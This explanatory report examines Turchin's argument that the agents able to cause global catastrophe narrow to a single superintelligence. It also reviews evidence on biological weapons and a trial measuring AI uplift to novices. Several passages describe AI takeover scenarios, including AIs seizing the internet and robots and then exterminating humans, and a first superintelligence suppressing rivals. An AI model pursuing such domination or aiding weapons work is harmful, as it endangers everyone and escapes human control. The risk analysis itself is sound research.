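# Whether a single superintelligent AI is the end of a shrinking line of agents able to cause global catastrophe

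## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Research on global catastrophic risk concerns events that could kill a large share of humanity or cause civilisation to collapse. Much of it covers the means, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. A smaller part covers which agents could cause such an event, how many there are, and how their number changes as technology advances.

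Alexey Turchin posted *The map of agents which may create x-risks* on 13 October 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI risk, to accompany a chart. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss.) He briefly describes how the number of agents able to cause a global catastrophe changes over time. In his sequence, no agent has the means at first. Superpowers acquire them, then smaller and smaller agents do, until millions of people have biotechnology laboratories at home. He ends the sequence with "In the end there will be only one agent - SuperAI."

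He makes this argument in three sentences. He gives no dates and no figure except "millions", and he does not explain how millions of agents become one. He concludes that the most plausible ways to lower the risk are to reduce the number of agents and to increase their "morality" and intelligence.

### Torres on agents and tools

Turchin took his subject from Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk who published as Phil Torres at the time. Torres complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies closely but said almost nothing about who might use them. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016), published in February, made this case with four types of agent. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a longer article published in August, included the five types that Turchin lists in his post.

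The August article argues that a catastrophe of the kind Torres has in mind requires both a tool and an agent, as an engineered pandemic requires an engineer. A tool is any technology that an agent could use to reach its ends. An agent is any entity, whatever its material, that can choose its own actions in the world, such as a person, a group, a state or a machine. Torres illustrates why both matter with two imaginary worlds, one where a peaceable, almost never violent population has many technologies that could annihilate a species, and another where a warlike population has only one. Counting only the tools would wrongly rank the peaceable world as more dangerous.

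Other definitions of agency are looser. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and distinguishes several kinds and levels of it. By that definition, an AI system can be an agent to some degree. Turchin wants to count agents, so Torres's definition, under which something either is or is not an agent, suits his purpose better.

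Torres also distinguishes error from terror, meaning accidental from intended harm, and the February essay credits this distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. Torres argues that few agents would intend human extinction, because they would have to want their own death too. Most states and most political terrorists want to change the world and go on living in it. But anyone who holds the tool can make a mistake with it, so Torres expects far more agents who might destroy civilisation by accident than on purpose. In a December essay, *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) calculates that if 500 people out of ten billion had access to a "doomsday button", and each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pushing it by accident, collapse within the decade would be about 99 per cent likely.

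The five types in the August article are these:

- **Superintelligence**, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Torres agrees with those who consider it the greatest long-term threat.
- **Idiosyncratic actors**, who have private grievances. One of Torres's examples is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who in 2004 armoured a bulldozer and knocked down buildings in his town after a zoning dispute.
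- **Ecoterrorists**, who would sacrifice humanity or industrial society for the sake of the biosphere.
- **Religious terrorists**, above all those who expect an apocalypse and want to help it along. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 12 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the standard case.
- **Rogue states**, which the February essay did not include as a type. Torres thinks them unlikely to seek extinction but able to impose a lasting tyranny.

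For Torres, a narrow AI system is a tool that a person can use to do harm, but a system that reaches human-level intelligence becomes an agent in its own right. This sets superintelligence apart from the rest of the list, and it makes the last step of Turchin's sequence a different sort of change from the earlier ones. In the earlier stages a tool spreads to more and more people, while in the last stage the tool itself becomes the agent.

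Torres does say that the number of "token agents" able to harm society is growing, because the technologies are becoming more powerful and some are becoming easier for groups and individuals to obtain. (A "token" is an individual case of a type. Heemeyer is one token of the idiosyncratic type, which Torres suspects has the most potential members.) But harming society takes far less capability than causing a global catastrophe, and Torres gives no count of the agents able to do either.

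### What Turchin changed

Turchin added superpowers to the list of agents because they created most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations because they are at the forefront of AI development. He also added "pseudo-rational" agents who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail or gamble with civilisation for their own benefit. He included the people who work to prevent existential risk too, because they could overlook an obvious danger or publish an idea that inspires a terrorist.

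His chart sorts many of these agents by colour. Red marks existing agents who already have the technology to destroy humanity, such as superpowers and "arrogant scientists". Yellow marks existing agents who are willing but lack the means, such as the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. (Torres notes that the Movement rejects violence and coercion, so its place on the chart is doubtful.) Green marks conceivable agents who do not exist. Blue marks agents who would become dangerous only with future technology, such as children who tinker with pathogens.

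Turchin and Torres disagree about how much motives matter. Turchin holds that once dangerous technology has spread widely, only the number of agents who have it will matter, not their exact motives. He presumably means that among enough people, someone will have any given motive or make any given mistake. Torres's two worlds suggest that motives do matter, at least for deliberate harm, because a very large population of capable agents could be safe if none of them wished to kill anyone.

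Torres also gives some reasons to doubt Turchin's practical conclusion. In the August article, Torres proposes that greater intelligence brings no general ability to avoid errors, and points out that humans, the most intelligent animals on Earth, are the only ones to have caused climate change and built nuclear weapons. The December essay is more favourable to Turchin because it mentions studies in which general intelligence correlates with fewer accidents, though Torres sees no connection between moral character and accidents. The two remarks are compatible, because the studies compare people with other people, while the August argument extrapolates from a single species to a machine. That extrapolation is weak evidence in either direction.

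Having fewer agents might not reduce the risk. Torres lists a world government with absolute control over everyone as an example of an existential catastrophe, and even a benevolent world government could fall to a demagogue. A reader of Turchin's post similarly objected that competition between nations shows which policies work, and that a world government would end it. Someone replied that a world government might make a fatal mistake, but so might several warring states, and that they didn't know which was better.

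### The 2025 taxonomy

Nine years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) made a similar classification for AI alone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* sorts events in which all or almost all humans die into five categories: killing intended by a state, by an institution, by an individual or small group, or by the AI itself, and killing that nobody intended. Every such event fits at least one category, and Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest that fits so that the categories don't overlap.

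Each category comes with a story. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a fixed line, and the automatic responses escalate into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen for which only the company has a vaccine. In a third, a small group of people who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until the plan works. In the story where no one intends the harm, machines gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve.

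In this scheme, states, companies, individuals and AI systems are dangerous at the same time, and no category replaces another over time. The unintended case is even harder to fit into Turchin's picture, because no agent chooses the catastrophe, so a count of the agents who could choose one would leave it out. Torres (2023) has since moved partly in this direction in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*. Torres classifies agents by their aims, from killing a large part of humanity to causing extinction, and proposes combining this with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would bear most responsibility if a catastrophe happened.

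### Three numbers

Turchin's sequence combines three quantities. Neither he nor Torres separates them, so the division that follows is this report's interpretation of their texts.

- The **smallest capable group** is the fewest people who could together cause a global catastrophe with the technology of the day.
- The **number of capable actors** is how many independent agents could cause a global catastrophe if they chose to.
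- The **number of top-level powers** is how many agents no other agent can overrule or stop.

| Stage in Turchin's sequence | Smallest capable group | Number of capable actors | Number of top-level powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | No group is large enough | None | Many states |
| Superpowers | The state apparatus of a superpower | A few | A few |
| Smaller and smaller agents | An organisation, then a small team | Growing | A few, if states keep control |
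| Millions with laboratories at home | One person | Millions | A few, if states can still police individuals |
| One "SuperAI" | No humans at all | One | One |

The stages and the word "millions" come from Turchin. Most of the other entries are inferences from what he wrote, and nothing he wrote determines the number of top-level powers in any row before the last.

The smallest group able to cause a global catastrophe shrinks from each row of the table to the next. The number of capable actors rises from none to a few and then to millions, before dropping to one at the end. The number tends to rise as the group shrinks because more actors meet the requirements. Only a few have the resources of a superpower, but once a catastrophe takes just one trained person with modest equipment, everyone with that training and equipment is a candidate. Extending the trend in the first four rows would therefore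 lead to more capable actors, so something else has to happen before there is only one.

The number of top-level powers can differ from the number of capable actors. A person with a pathogen in the garage is a capable actor, but the police can arrest that person if they learn of the plan in time. Millions of capable actors could therefore live under a few dozen governments, or under one. The two numbers can also match, as with two nuclear-armed superpowers, which are both capable actors and top-level powers because neither can stop the other without suffering unacceptable losses.

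All of these counts depend on how bad an event must be to qualify. Turchin writes as though a "global catastrophe" and an existential risk were the same thing. Torres distinguishes them in the February essay, arguing that many more agents might start a catastrophe from which humanity recovers than would want to end the species. Critch and Tsimerman count only events that kill almost everyone. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe but would not meet their definition. The smallest group able to cause a global catastrophe could therefore be much smaller than the smallest group able to kill almost everyone.

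### Two readings of the last step

"Only one agent" can mean that the number of humans needed for a catastrophe has fallen to zero. An AI that could design a weapon, obtain the materials for it and release the weapon would need no human accomplice. This fits the trend in the smallest group capable of causing a catastrophe, which shrinks from a superpower to a team to one person and then to no one. But this reading doesn't limit the number of such AIs, which might grow as the number of home laboratories did if computing power became cheap.

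The words can also mean that one AI remains and all its rivals, whether people, states or other AIs, are gone. Turchin's phrasing fits this stronger reading better. This reading is a claim about the numbers of both capable actors and top-level powers, and the earlier trend does not support it.

Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI with intent fits the weaker reading but not the stronger one. A social media system acquires a copy of a more general AI, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. After a war they rule together, and they eventually exterminate the remaining humans. They need no human help with the final killing, but there are two of them, which Critch and Tsimerman call an oligarchy. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) allows for more variety: a singleton, an "AI-oligopoly" in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable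 balance, and a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number of them. Turchin himself later listed a network of AIs that police one another as an alternative to a single one.

The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be an AI, but a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify. A singleton may contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, much as citizens do in a liberal state.

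The definition makes a singleton the only top-level power but does not limit how many other agents could cause a global catastrophe. A singleton can prevent threats to itself, but a man with a deadly virus might threaten millions of people without threatening the machine that rules them. If the machine did not care about those people, it might leave him alone. Turchin's "only one agent" is therefore a stronger condition, because it requires that nobody else be able to cause a global catastrophe.

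Turchin also leaves unclear whether his single AI would be the last threat to humanity or a protection against other threats. Torres includes superintelligence among the agents who might destroy the world, and Turchin's chart uses the same list. Yet right after mentioning the single AI, Turchin advises that fewer agents would lower the risk. His roadmap for preventing catastrophes (Turchin 2014, revised until 2017) makes the hopeful interpretation more likely, because it lists a "Super AI which prevents all possible risks" under "Singleton". Such an AI would be able to destroy humanity but would use its power to stop everyone else from doing so. Under either interpretation only one agent could destroy humanity, so the outcome would depend on that agent's goals.

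### The argument as premises

With the stronger reading of the last step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advancing technology reduces the smallest capable group, from a superpower to a single person.
2. As the group shrinks, the number of capable actors grows into the millions, because nobody manages to keep the technology from most of the people who could use it.
3. AI developers eventually build a superintelligence that chooses its own actions and can cause a global catastrophe without human help.
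4. They do so after the number of capable actors has reached the millions, and before any of those actors has caused a catastrophe that ends AI development.
5. Some process then removes or disarms every other capable actor, human and machine, and one superintelligence remains.
6. Therefore the sequence of agents ends with one.

Turchin's advice needs a further premise, that fewer, more moral and more intelligent agents make a catastrophe less likely.

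Premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if premise 5 is false. The world would then contain millions of dangerous people and one or more superintelligences, so the sequence would end with many dangerous agents instead of one. Turchin offers no mechanism for premise 5, but others have proposed three ways the number could fall from many to one.

People could set up a single authority, by treaty or by force, because they fear what millions of capable actors might do. Torres has argued for a ruling superintelligence for this kind of reason. Bostrom hypothesizes that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he doesn't specify what kind of authority it would be. A world government run by people would reduce the number of top-level powers to one without Turchin's AI.

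The first superintelligence could instead block later ones. It, or whoever controls it, would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological or other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. In Bostrom's general description, an agency with such an advantage uses its superior technology to prevent others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its own security. Whether it can do so depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts.

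Several superintelligences could also merge, or cooperate so closely that they act as one. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. *AI risk model* (2016), a post on Kaj Sotala's website, discusses a group of AIs with shared goals, most plausibly built by the same developer. It raises the question of how to distinguish several AIs that share all their information from one AI with many parts. In such cases, whether only one agent remains may depend on how an observer counts.

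Some observations would be evidence for or against the argument. If biotechnology kept spreading but controls on materials and knowledge held steady the number of actors able to cause a global catastrophe, premise 2 would be false even though premise 1 was true. If a superintelligence appeared while only states and a few laboratories had that ability, Turchin's order would be wrong, because there would have been no stage in which millions had it. If two superintelligences lasted for decades and neither could stop the other, that would be strong evidence against the claim that one remains, though it would be consistent with the claim that a catastrophe no longer needs people. Evidence for premise 5 would be a leading developer whose advantage kept widening as its AI improved itself, or rival powers that gave up control of their systems to a common authority.

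## Did technology before AI reduce the number of people needed to cause a catastrophe?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, predicted before Turchin's post that catastrophic power would pass from states to individuals. Joy (2000) argued in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* that practical obstacles had limited who could build the worst weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments protected closely, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

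Joy also pointed to self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism can multiply, and so could a robot that builds copies of itself. The harm no longer depends on how much of the weapon the attacker can make. If Joy was right, the smallest group able to cause a catastrophe could in principle shrink to one person.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer whom Torres credits with the distinction between error and terror, made a more guarded prediction three years later. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) thought it conceivable that ordinary citizens would one day have the destructive power that only the leaders of the nuclear superpowers had in the twentieth century. If millions of people could set off a doomsday machine, one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. But he suspected that such a world was too unstable ever to exist. He expected that long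 before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. Repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might then make society regress.

The millions of people Rees expected can match a major terrorist attack, so they are much less dangerous than Turchin's millions, who can cause a global catastrophe. If Rees was right about the house of cards, society might break down before technology gave millions of people the power Turchin described.

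The best-known version of the claim is a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a "Moore's Law for Mad Science" under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, and *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, an article on a futurist's website, treats it as tongue-in-cheek. Unlike transistor counts, the IQ needed to destroy the world has never been measured, so there is no data to show a trend. The forum post *open problems in the law of mad science* takes the underlying worry seriously but calls the law "vague and imprecise". It replaces Yudkowsky's figures with unknowns, a drop of x points every y years, suggests that x and y have probably changed over the history of science, and offers a guess that they depend mostly on economic growth.

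Taken literally, the joke illustrates how the smallest capable group and the number of capable actors are connected. Suppose that destroying the world took an IQ of 175 and nothing else. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2,300 of the world's eight billion people would qualify. At the joke's rate, the requirement would fall to 160 after 22.5 years, and about 250,000 people would qualify. After another 22.5 years it would be 145, and about 11 million would. A steady fall in the requirement can therefore take the number of capable actors from thousands to millions within a lifetime. The starting point of 175 is invented, and a real attack also takes training, materials and money, so these figures are not a forecast.

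### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against a general trend in which the ability to cause a catastrophe passes from states to individuals. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examined whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Seventy-eight years after the first nuclear explosions, it still discussed a terrorist bomb, stolen or home-made, as a future possibility.

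The obstacles that Joy described explain much of this. The spread of knowledge does little to help a group that cannot obtain the material for a bomb. The equipment is another obstacle. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) contrasts the elaborate, conspicuous and specialised equipment behind a nuclear weapon with the small-scale equipment of biotechnology, which has many peaceful uses. Governments can find and control conspicuous equipment more easily. Joy wrote that rare materials and secret information protected the world "at least for a time", so he did not claim that the barrier would be permanent.

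A global catastrophe would also take far more than one bomb. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a terrorist nuclear explosion in New York would be catastrophic for the city but would not threaten humanity, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences. They consider it implausible that terrorists could obtain enough weapons to threaten humanity directly. No terrorist group has built even one nuclear bomb, and a group that did would still be far from having a superpower's arsenal.

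In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, puts the number of individuals who could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe at two and describes that number as stable. He does not name them, but he presumably means the presidents of the United States and Russia. He is counting the people who could start a catastrophe, but carrying one out takes far more than one person, because a president who orders a nuclear attack relies on the thousands of people who build, maintain and launch the weapons.

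A small group without nuclear weapons might still cause a catastrophe by provoking a war between states that have them. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways this could happen. Attackers could interfere with the computer systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of an attack, or they could stage an attack and make a rival state appear responsible. Either method might take far fewer people than building a nuclear force. But these computer systems are among the best protected in the world, and a staged attack would work only if political and military leaders reacted as the attackers hoped, probably during a period of severe tension. Kallenborn and Ackerman call staging an attack uncertain and unreliable.

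The possibility that a small group could trick a nuclear power into war only partly fits Turchin's trend. Small groups could have tried this during the Cold War, so it did not depend on weapons becoming cheaper. However, newer technology may have made deception easier, and Kallenborn and Ackerman mention better hacking and faked video. Causing a global catastrophe with one's own nuclear weapons still takes the apparatus of a major nuclear state. A much smaller group might be able to start a nuclear war by trickery, but its success would depend on other people's decisions.

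### Chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, came closer than most groups to combining apocalyptic aims with a serious search for weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed the cult had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. It then looked for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device that could cause earthquakes.

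The cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the toll as 13 dead and thousands injured, one more death than in Torres's account. The attack did not start the war that Asahara wanted. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of groups like this have "vastly outweighed their capability".

Aum is good evidence that a private group can make and use a chemical weapon, which Joy associated with large programmes. It is much weaker evidence that such a group could cause a global catastrophe. Killing 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, would take roughly six million attacks as deadly as the one in Tokyo. A more competent group would do more damage per attack, but a chemical does not multiply after its release, so the attackers would have to make and spread enough of it to reach all their victims. Kallenborn and Ackerman list biological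 and nuclear weapons, but not chemical ones, as having the potential to threaten humanity.

The minimum number of people needed to commit mass murder with chemicals may well have fallen, but it is doubtful that any group, or even any state, could cause a global catastrophe with chemicals alone. Counting the people able to make nerve agents would therefore not show how many agents belong on Turchin's chart.

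### Biological weapons

The trend that Turchin describes has its best support in biology. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biotechnology the only existing source of weapons with which terrorists might even plausibly threaten humanity's survival on their own. Their reason is the one Joy gave. Organisms reproduce, contagious ones pass from person to person, and so a small release has no obvious upper limit on the harm it might do. (Joy's other self-replicating weapon, the nanorobot, does not exist, and some scientists doubt that anyone could build one.)

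Killing many people with a disease is much easier than killing nearly everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass deaths. They are less sure about extinction, because natural limits on disease and the human response to an outbreak would make it harder, and traditional microbiology would be unlikely to overcome these obstacles. They worry about newer biotechnology and what they call deskilling, a fall in the education, skill and experience that the work requires.

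There is good evidence that technology before AI reduced the skill needed for some biological work. Student teams compete each year in iGEM, a genetic engineering contest, and the winners do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do a few years earlier. In 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that it had synthesised horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but harmless to people. Rees and Pinker describe this work and also mention the fall in the cost of reading a human genome, from $3 billion for the first draft to less than $1,000 by 2021. The genome example is the least relevant, because reading DNA is harmless and requires different skills from making a virus that spreads.

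These examples all come from organised teams, and none produced a weapon. They support the part of Turchin's sequence in which capability moves from large organisations to small ones, but the final move to one person at home would be an extrapolation.

### How many people have the skills?

Rees wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He made this estimate in an argument he published with a bet on the subject, and he did not explain how he arrived at such a wide range.

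Sotos tried to count the people who could create, or at least copy, a plague capable of ending civilisation. He assumed that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques could do so. As a proxy for such people, he used scientists who had published at least five articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword, and found about 180,000. He then considered the objection that an attacker would also need money for staff and equipment, and made an alternative count of people and families wealthy enough to pay for them.

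| What an attack would require | How many qualify, according to Sotos |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques | About 180,000 people |
| $1 billion | 2,755 people and families |
| $10 billion | 228 people and families |
| $50 billion | About two dozen people and families |

The largest figure is several thousand times the smallest, entirely because of different assumptions about what the attack requires. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative. He bases the billion-dollar case on the opinion of one unnamed molecular geneticist he knew in 2014.

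The figure of 180,000 could be too high or too low. It omits skilled people in industry who rarely publish, and everyone who trained after 2015. But it includes many people who could not do what Sotos assumes. Scientific papers usually have several authors, and one of them may have analysed the data without doing the laboratory work. A scientist who has mastered the techniques of one speciality may be a beginner in another. Most importantly, Sotos counted people who had published five papers on genetics and had to assume that they were able to end civilisation. Publishing those papers is evidence only that they know genetics.

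Critics of high estimates usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through years of work and cannot easily write down. A person may read every published step of an experiment and still fail at it without that skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman make this point about future weapons in general, and judge the risk much lower if the work requires tacit knowledge. If the point applies to biology, published information could spread to millions of people while the number able to use it grew only as fast as laboratories trained new staff.

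Specialists disagree about how strong the barrier is. Some cited by Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the threat overblown, pointing to persistent technical obstacles, especially for non-state groups, and to how much biologists still do not know about how genes interact. Others believe that at least one of these threats is almost certain to appear. In one study, the US National Academies identified bottlenecks in modifying and creating pathogens but accepted that people could overcome most or all of them in time. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect that terrorists might be able to make such a weapon in the fairly near future, even if they cannot today.

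Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering at MIT, gave less weight to laboratory obstacles in September 2026. *AI biosecurity* quotes him asking colleagues to stop confidently asserting that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He argued that a laboratory could use existing techniques to build certain viruses from a credible design within weeks or months. If he is right, such designs would be scarcer than the practical skill to carry them out. Esvelt was writing about AI, but this part of his argument concerns what biologists can already do. It is an expert's judgement and does not include a count of people with the necessary skills.

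Given this evidence, the smallest group able to carry out a serious biological attack has probably shrunk. The evidence does not show that one person could cause a global catastrophe without AI. The estimates here are too uncertain to show whether the number of capable actors is zero, a few hundred or many thousands, so Turchin's figure of "millions" remains a guess.

### What the bet between Rees and Pinker tested

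Rees bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. Covid-19 then caused far more casualties than the bet required, but the terms excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

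The two men put off deciding their bet in early 2021 because they could not rule out a lab leak. Pinker explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they later agreed to decide it by a question about the virus's origin on Metaculus, a forecasting website. He won on those terms, but accepts that this did not resolve the scientific question.

The result is only weak evidence about the number of capable actors. An attack requires someone who has the ability, wants to use it and succeeds, so a period without one could mean that any of these is rare. A victory for Rees would have been hard to interpret too. If a leak had decided the bet, it would have shown that a professional laboratory could start a pandemic by accident, not that a loner could start one on purpose. A million casualties would also be too few to count as a global catastrophe, at about one person in 8,000. So were the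 deaths from Covid-19 in its first 18 months, which Sotos puts at about four million, or one person in 2,000.

### Ability and intent

Pinker argued mainly that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. He also argued that technological feats are rarely the work of one evil genius, and that complicated plots tend to fail because of accidents, incompetence, defections and surveillance. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

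Successful biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit that works on long-term risks, says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind, and answers that most people do not want to commit it. According to the article, those who do want to seldom have the biological expertise and resources that a deadly attack requires.

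Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, is an exception to the idea that clever people do not become killers. Kallenborn and Ackerman list him among those who would have been happy to destroy civilisation. According to Joy, his bombs killed three people over 17 years, and the world was lucky that he was not a molecular biologist. The case supports Joy's view that the weapon within reach matters, though it also shows that intelligence and persistence alone did not give Kaczynski the power to do what he wanted.

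Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to exterminate humanity, because people's beliefs and troubles are so varied. But the members of a group usually have to share that aim, and few ideologies could persuade several people to work towards it. Besides the apocalyptic beliefs and radical environmentalism on Torres's list, Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else. It could seem to justify killing everyone so that nobody suffers, but they know of no violent group that has openly adopted it.

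The step from a small team to a single person matters more than it might seem, because the members of a team usually have to share an aim. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would kill much of humanity if they could. That would be about two of Sotos's 180,000 scientists. If an attack took a team of five, those two would have to find each other and recruit or deceive three more people, any of whom might go to the police. If it took one person, either of them could act alone. Needing a team is not complete protection, since a billionaire might hire specialists who did not know the purpose of their work. Kallenborn and Ackerman believe that causing harm on this scale is still much harder for an individual than for a group.

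Willing actors also want different things. Torres's 2023 scheme lists two aims between mass killing and extinction: destroying civilisation, and setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war. Aum wanted such a war. An actor's aim limits which weapons are useful. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. A weapon that left the planet uninhabitable would have defeated the group's purpose. Rees and Pinker similarly argue that governments, and terrorists with specific goals, have reason to avoid contagious weapons because nobody can predict how far they will spread.

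None of these limits applies to accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Rees and Pinker write that many hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous pathogens, and that a leak from the Pirbright site in Surrey caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock in 2007. The relevant agents for accidental harm may be these laboratories. They are organisations with trained staff, and their number depends on how much research governments and companies pay for.

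### Evidence for and against this step

The Soviet security apparatus killed a million people in 1937 and 1938, according to the figure Sotos cites, while Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 in Tokyo and Kaczynski killed three. The state killed far more people than the group or the lone actor, but three hand-picked cases cannot establish a trend, and the Soviet killings did not depend on advanced technology. A proper test would compare the deadliest attacks by states, groups and lone actors in each decade to see whether the death tolls for groups and lone actors rose as technology improved. A steady rise among lone actors would support Joy and Rees. If the tolls stayed flat for decades while biotechnology became cheaper, that would suggest that a lack of practical skill or intent was still limiting deaths.

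Failed plots would help tell those two explanations apart. If many people tried to make a biological weapon and failed, the main barrier would be a lack of ability, which better tools could remove. If hardly anyone tried, the main barrier would be a lack of intent, and many people might already be capable without anyone noticing. Trials in which people of varying experience attempted harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty without AI would measure ability more directly and could replace Sotos's proxy.

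If a private group made its own material for a nuclear bomb, that would be strong evidence that the oldest barrier had failed, though the group would still be far short of an arsenal. Further decades without such a group would confirm that a technology can remain limited to states long after the science behind it is widely known.

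## Is AI putting catastrophic power within reach of individuals?

Before AI, someone who wanted to kill on a huge scale usually lacked the skill to do it alone, and anyone they tried to recruit might refuse or go to the police. AI could reduce the number of people needed for such an attack, either by supplying expertise or by doing work that would otherwise require another person.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes an extreme case of AI supplying expertise, in which a doomsday cultist asks a superintelligence to design a fast-spreading, highly lethal virus and then to help make and release it. Nielsen observes that people with apocalyptic aims have mostly been incompetent, and worries that AI may "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". The scenario assumes a system far more capable than today's, so it illustrates where the trend could lead but is not evidence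 of how far it has gone.

If software replaced the helpers, an attacker would no longer have to find people who shared the aim and would keep it secret. But a commercial AI system can also refuse to help, and the company that runs it can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and report users. That oversight disappears with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it in private.

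### Laboratory trials in biology

The best direct evidence about expertise comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. The participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which materials to choose.

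The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. Of its members, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success, but they put the probability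 that it helped at about 85 per cent. They added this analysis afterwards because so few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The small number of completions also weakens the main result. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models had no effect.

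Hong and colleagues also looked at why the models helped so little. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills have to be seen and practised. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on such skills. Unwritten skill seems to be a bigger barrier for some techniques than for others.

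These findings don't establish what later models can do. Newer systems make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and people are getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial also left out much of what a real project would require. The laboratory was already equipped, the tasks were separate, and some were simplified, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

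### Larger gains on paper

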